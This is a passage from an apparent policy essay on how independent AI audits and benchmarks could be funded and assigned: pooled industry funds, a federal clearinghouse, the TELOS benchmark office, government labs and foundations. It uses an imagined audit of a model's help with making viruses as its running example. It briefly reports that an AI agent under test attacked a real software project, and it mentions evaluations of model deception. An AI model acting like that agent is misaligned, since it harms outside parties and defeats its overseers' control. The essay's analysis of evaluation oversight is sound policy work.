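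In the imagined audit, the developer could choose a firm known for being easy to work with and ask it to check only whether employees had followed the company's own procedures. The auditor might then truthfully report that the controls worked as designed, even though no one had tested the model's answers to questions about viruses.

If the auditor found the problem, the board's committee would learn of it, which is useful because directors who ignore a written warning may later have to explain themselves in court. But the public would learn of it only if the company or the auditor disclosed it. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding.

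Some auditors also object to the terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who do poor work. Both articles are by people who sell audits and would gain from rules that favoured established firms. Their complaint is still plausible, because a developer that can meet the requirement by hiring any auditor has little reason to pay for a thorough audit.

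### A fund that hires the evaluators

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the evaluator in the imagined audit would work for the fund. If the evaluator refused to drop the finding, the developer could not retaliate by giving next year's contract to someone else.

Leading companies might each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent $40 billion would pay $20 million, enough for ten audits like the hypothetical one. Koivula and Tlaie expect contributions of roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, but they base this on total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so a charge on AI spending alone would raise less. Companies would also have a reason to argue that a new data centre was not for general-purpose AI. Still, two companies at the top of the range would together contribute about as much as Britain spends on its AI Security Institute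 each year.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which evaluators qualified and which methods they could use, and it would move them to a different company after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel. Koivula and Tlaie also want sanctions for companies that retaliate, but a voluntary fund has few sanctions it can use. If the fund expelled a company, it would lose that company's money and release the company from further audits.

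Developers would keep some influence over the fund. If four contributed equally, each could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the fund's income. A client can put more pressure on a small evaluator with only one or two customers, but the threat would still matter to the fund's managers. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the founding members together, which would give developers an early say in the rules. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI when the plan came out, and organisations like SaferAI could apply to the fund for work.

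The plan's cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. A pooled fund would address only part of that problem, because an evaluator paid by the fund for its audits could still sell advice to the developer it was auditing, unless the fund's rules prohibited this. After Enron, Congress restricted consulting by auditors but still let companies choose and pay their auditors.

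Koivula and Tlaie's example of success dates from 1865, when a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed a person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of the inspection organisations known as TÜV. The owners had good reason to want honest inspections, because an explosion would wreck their own factories and their association would have to pay for the damage. AI developers have less reason, since a virus made with a model's help would mostly harm people with no connection to the company.

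In September 2018, TÜV SÜD's Brazilian branch certified that a dam at Brumadinho was stable. It had been hired by the dam's owner, the mining company Vale. The dam collapsed the following January, killing 270 people. A pooled fund would at least have kept Vale from choosing its own inspector.

### A federal clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a clearinghouse that would also separate developers from their auditors, but under government oversight. It would set minimum standards for auditors, use the fees to help new firms enter the field, and assign an auditor to each job. In the imagined audit, it could choose a firm that had never worked for the developer.

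The Federation argues that safety claims about AI now rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on vendors they have chosen. But the British and American government centres also test models, without charging developers. The Federation's claim is more accurate for companies that don't give those centres access.

The Federation would rather have the government supervise private auditors than do the testing itself, partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions will make it harder for agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission.

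This would give politicians less direct influence over the tests. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and a president who could replace its leaders could influence which auditors it accredited and where it sent them. The White House's involvement in the Commerce Department's testing centre makes this a realistic concern.

Financial auditing is the closest precedent for the plan. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. *A New Day at the PCAOB*, by the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, explains that the board approves audit standards, inspects audit firms and can take action against them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, appoints all five board members and approves the board's budget. Public companies and brokers pay for the board through fees, according to PolicyRisk's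 *SEC Greenlights Audit Board's 2026 Budget and Fees* (2026).

However, those fees are compulsory, while the clearinghouse's would be optional. The board also does not assign auditors, so its record provides no evidence about whether neutral assignment works. Neutral assignment is the boldest part of the Federation's plan and the part that would help most in the imagined audit.

The board's recent history also shows that such a body can change direction quickly. In January 2026 the Commission appointed four new members, including a chair who had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms. Gunderson Dettmer expected the board's priorities to become friendlier to industry. But critics still have an identifiable body to question. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* describes a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about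 the board's response to several financial risks, including the complex arrangements behind AI investment. The board said it would answer her directly.

The Federation also compares AI with drugs and aircraft, whose makers cannot certify their own products. But companies still do much of the testing in both industries. Drug makers pay for and run most of the trials that regulators review. American aviation regulators delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two crashes killed 346 people. Both industries face stricter rules than AI developers do, but neither is an example of a neutral party choosing the evaluator.

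The small number of qualified evaluators would be a problem for any clearinghouse. If only three firms can run a trial on biological weapons and two have recently worked for the developer, only one is left to assign. Easier accreditation would add firms to the list, but weaker ones. The fees for new entrants could help, though building the necessary expertise takes years.

### Getting companies to take part

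Joining the fund or the clearinghouse is voluntary, so the companies that most need an audit may be the least likely to get one. A developer that expects a good result has a reason to join, because an independent report would reassure its customers, but one that expects a bad result can decline and keep its money.

This would matter less if customers treated a missing audit as a bad sign. The Decoder reports that audits could spread without a government mandate if business customers and insurers began to require them. Its article is about Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, who founded the nonprofit AVERI to campaign for independent audits. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest lower insurance premiums for audited companies. They admit that insurers would find this difficult because an AI failure could harm people around the world at once, so they want laws that make clear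 who is liable.

Legislators could also make audits compulsory. According to the White House accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the idea of independent verification, and that it appears in a bipartisan draft in Congress.

Developers' support is not necessarily reassuring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, if a law shielded companies that passed an audit from lawsuits, they would have a strong reason to prefer lenient auditors.

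A government that already pays for AI models can attach conditions to the money. India has chosen 12 organisations to develop models with public support, including computing power. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked for the organisations' published scores in eight areas, including reasoning, cybersecurity and Indian languages, and found none for ten of the 12. Agarwal is a senior official at India's identity authority, and Jain was an intern there.

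Only one of the organisations, Sarvam AI, published scores across several areas, and how capable its largest model appears depends heavily on the test. The model scored 98.6% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark that the leading developers in the comparison no longer reported because it was too easy. It scored 11.2% on Humanity's Last Exam when it could use tools, compared with 64.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

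Agarwal and Jain propose that developers with substantial public support should have to report scores on a common set of benchmarks, which officials would review regularly. The developers would also describe how they ran the tests, and outsiders would repeat some of the tests. This would cost very little compared with training a model. A developer that opted out would risk losing its public support.

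The requirement would have limits. Some of the ten organisations have not released a model yet, so a missing score does not mean that public money was wasted. Developers would also train their models for the tests on the official list. Indian languages have no widely shared benchmark, so somebody would have to pay for one before it could be listed. Because Agarwal and Jain studied abilities rather than safety, a list based on their eight areas would not include anything like the imagined virus test.

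### TELOS and the supply of new tests

TELOS would pay for benchmarks, whereas the fund and the clearinghouse would pay people to examine models. IFP argues that companies prefer benchmarks that help them sell products and academics prefer ones they can publish, so important scientific problems lack good benchmarks. This is a version of the argument that benchmarks are a public good.

TELOS would start as a 12-month pilot inside an existing agency such as NIST, with about ten programme managers. In the first three months, a group from several federal agencies would consult outside experts and choose five priorities. TELOS would then invite bids from universities, companies and nonprofits to build and run the tests. It would also consider unsolicited proposals and could support existing benchmarks. TELOS would publish the scores on a leaderboard.

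The pilot would cost $50 million, with $5 million for each of five evaluations and $25 million for staff, workshops and outside experts. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more in one year than NIST's series of search tests, TREC, cost over 19 years. IFP justifies the budget by citing the costs of earlier benchmarks. One of them, TheAgentCompany, took 3,000 hours of work, which IFP values at nearly $1 million, or more than $300 an hour. At $100 an hour, the work would have cost $300,000. A budget of $5 million per evaluation therefore looks generous for a set of questions, but it may be too little for a benchmark that needs a large new dataset.

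IFP's main example is a test of whether AI can use early trial data to predict which drugs will succeed in the final stage. A model that could do this would be very valuable because most promising drugs fail, often after companies have spent huge sums on trials. TELOS could pay a consortium to assemble anonymised records of past trials for the test.

Many results of past trials are already public, so a model might repeat an answer from its training data instead of predicting it. The safest test would use trials that are still running, but the organisers would have to wait for the results, which could take years. They could build such a test in a 12-month pilot, but the pilot might end before any scores were available.

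IFP cites good evidence that a benchmark can focus research. CASP, a long-running competition to predict the shapes of proteins, gave Google DeepMind a trusted way to measure AlphaFold, the system that many scientists think solved the problem. But IFP goes too far when it writes that abilities improve whenever a benchmark for them becomes widely used. Developers tend to adopt tests on which they already expect to make progress, so the progress may start before the benchmark is widely used.

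TELOS would also measure its success partly by whether leading AI companies used its benchmarks. That is sensible up to a point, since an unused benchmark achieves nothing. But it gives programme managers a reason to choose subjects that companies already like, even though the office is supposed to fund benchmarks on other subjects.

Officials and experts would choose the subjects, guided by what IFP calls American leadership. Clinical trials, new materials and cyber defence are reasonable priorities. Advice for disabled benefit claimants would probably not qualify, because the office would be devoted to scientific breakthroughs. Anyone could send in a proposal, but the plan gives the public no vote or formal way to object.

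TELOS could at most supply the test for the imagined audit. If the developer ran the test privately and got an alarming result, the developer could decline to submit the model to the leaderboard.

### Which tests governments should build themselves

TELOS would leave all development to outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory that would develop methods and benchmarks itself. The laboratory could recruit more competitively than an ordinary government office, but neither approach suits every test.

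In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose a way to decide case by case who should build an evaluation. A government institute can build it alone, build it with contractors, or fund an outside group to work independently. The AI company can also build it. Their method first rules out anyone who lacks the expertise, secret information, money or access to models that the work requires. It then selects the remaining candidate who would be quickest while being independent enough for the level of risk.

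The memo applies this to three tests:

| What the test measures | What its builders need | Recommended builder |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons | Possibly classified information, and extensive access to the model | Government |
| Whether a model helps people use public information to make biological weapons | Knowledge of biology, but no secrets and little special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies |
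| Whether outsiders can get a model to help with cyberattacks | Security skills, but mostly no secrets and little special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies |

The imagined virus test belongs in the second row. The government would not have to build it. Funding more than one group makes sense because few people know how to design such tests and nobody is sure which kinds of help matter most, so a single team could easily miss something. The memo says these studies should be fairly cheap, which seems optimistic for a trial with enough participants to give a clear answer.

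AI companies can build tests too, provided a public body could tell if a test was bad. Bad tests are easiest to detect when each question has a definite answer, as in mathematics, although FrontierMath's errors went unnoticed for well over a year. They are much harder to detect when a company tests whether its own model deceives people, because outsiders may disagree about what counts as deception.

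By the same reasoning, a benefits agency should build a test of welfare advice jointly with contractors, since the agency has the case files and the contractors know how to test models. A government can leave most mathematics tests to others because developers already pay for them and mistakes in them rarely hurt anyone.

Thurnherr and colleagues also draw on a study of audit systems in nine other industries. Governments, or auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the work where risks were high and information was sensitive, but too much government involvement could make a system less efficient. The memo therefore recommends that public institutes support a market of private evaluators, partly so that safety testing does not depend on one institute whose budget a government might cut.

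The recommended support goes beyond grants. A public institute could negotiate access to models for outside evaluators, so that their access doesn't depend on staying on good terms with a developer. It could also temporarily take on their legal liability. In July 2026, an agent that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing attacked a real software project, and such protection would have mattered to a small nonprofit in the same position.

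Several of the memo's contributors worked for organisations that could benefit from this support, including SecureBio and Apollo Research. The criteria help to decide who should build a test on a chosen subject, but not whether a government should next fund tests on viruses or on welfare advice.

### The case for leaving benchmarks to foundations

In 2025 Jensen and Reynolds, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued that foundations should fund benchmarking to keep it independent of both government and industry.

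Foundation funding is most attractive for tests in which a government has a stake. When the Commerce Department's centre measured how often models repeated Chinese state narratives, its main findings included no matching score for American state narratives. A foundation could pay for a test that covered both. It could also pay for tests of the AI systems that a government uses on its own citizens, which ministers may be reluctant to examine closely.

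Foundations can also afford to fund benchmarks. Open Philanthropy put $25 million into a single call for benchmarks of AI agents, the same amount that TELOS would spend on its five evaluations. Foundations can act quickly because they don't need a vote in Congress or a public tender.

But that money comes from very few funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds Epoch AI. If one foundation pays for much of a field, the foundation's staff greatly influence what the field measures, and voters cannot replace them. Evaluators may also avoid criticising a funder they depend on, just as they may avoid criticising a client.

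Philanthropic funding can also have ties to industry. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. According to The Decoder, Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but AI company employees often own shares in their employers. Other evaluators could, like METR, refuse donations from employees of the leading developers.

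Foundations also have no power to make a company cooperate. If a foundation paid the evaluator in the imagined audit, the evaluator could refuse to sign a confidentiality agreement and publish what it found about the virus. But the developer could then deny it access to the model before release. The evaluator would have to wait until the model went on sale, when anyone who wanted to make a virus could use it too.
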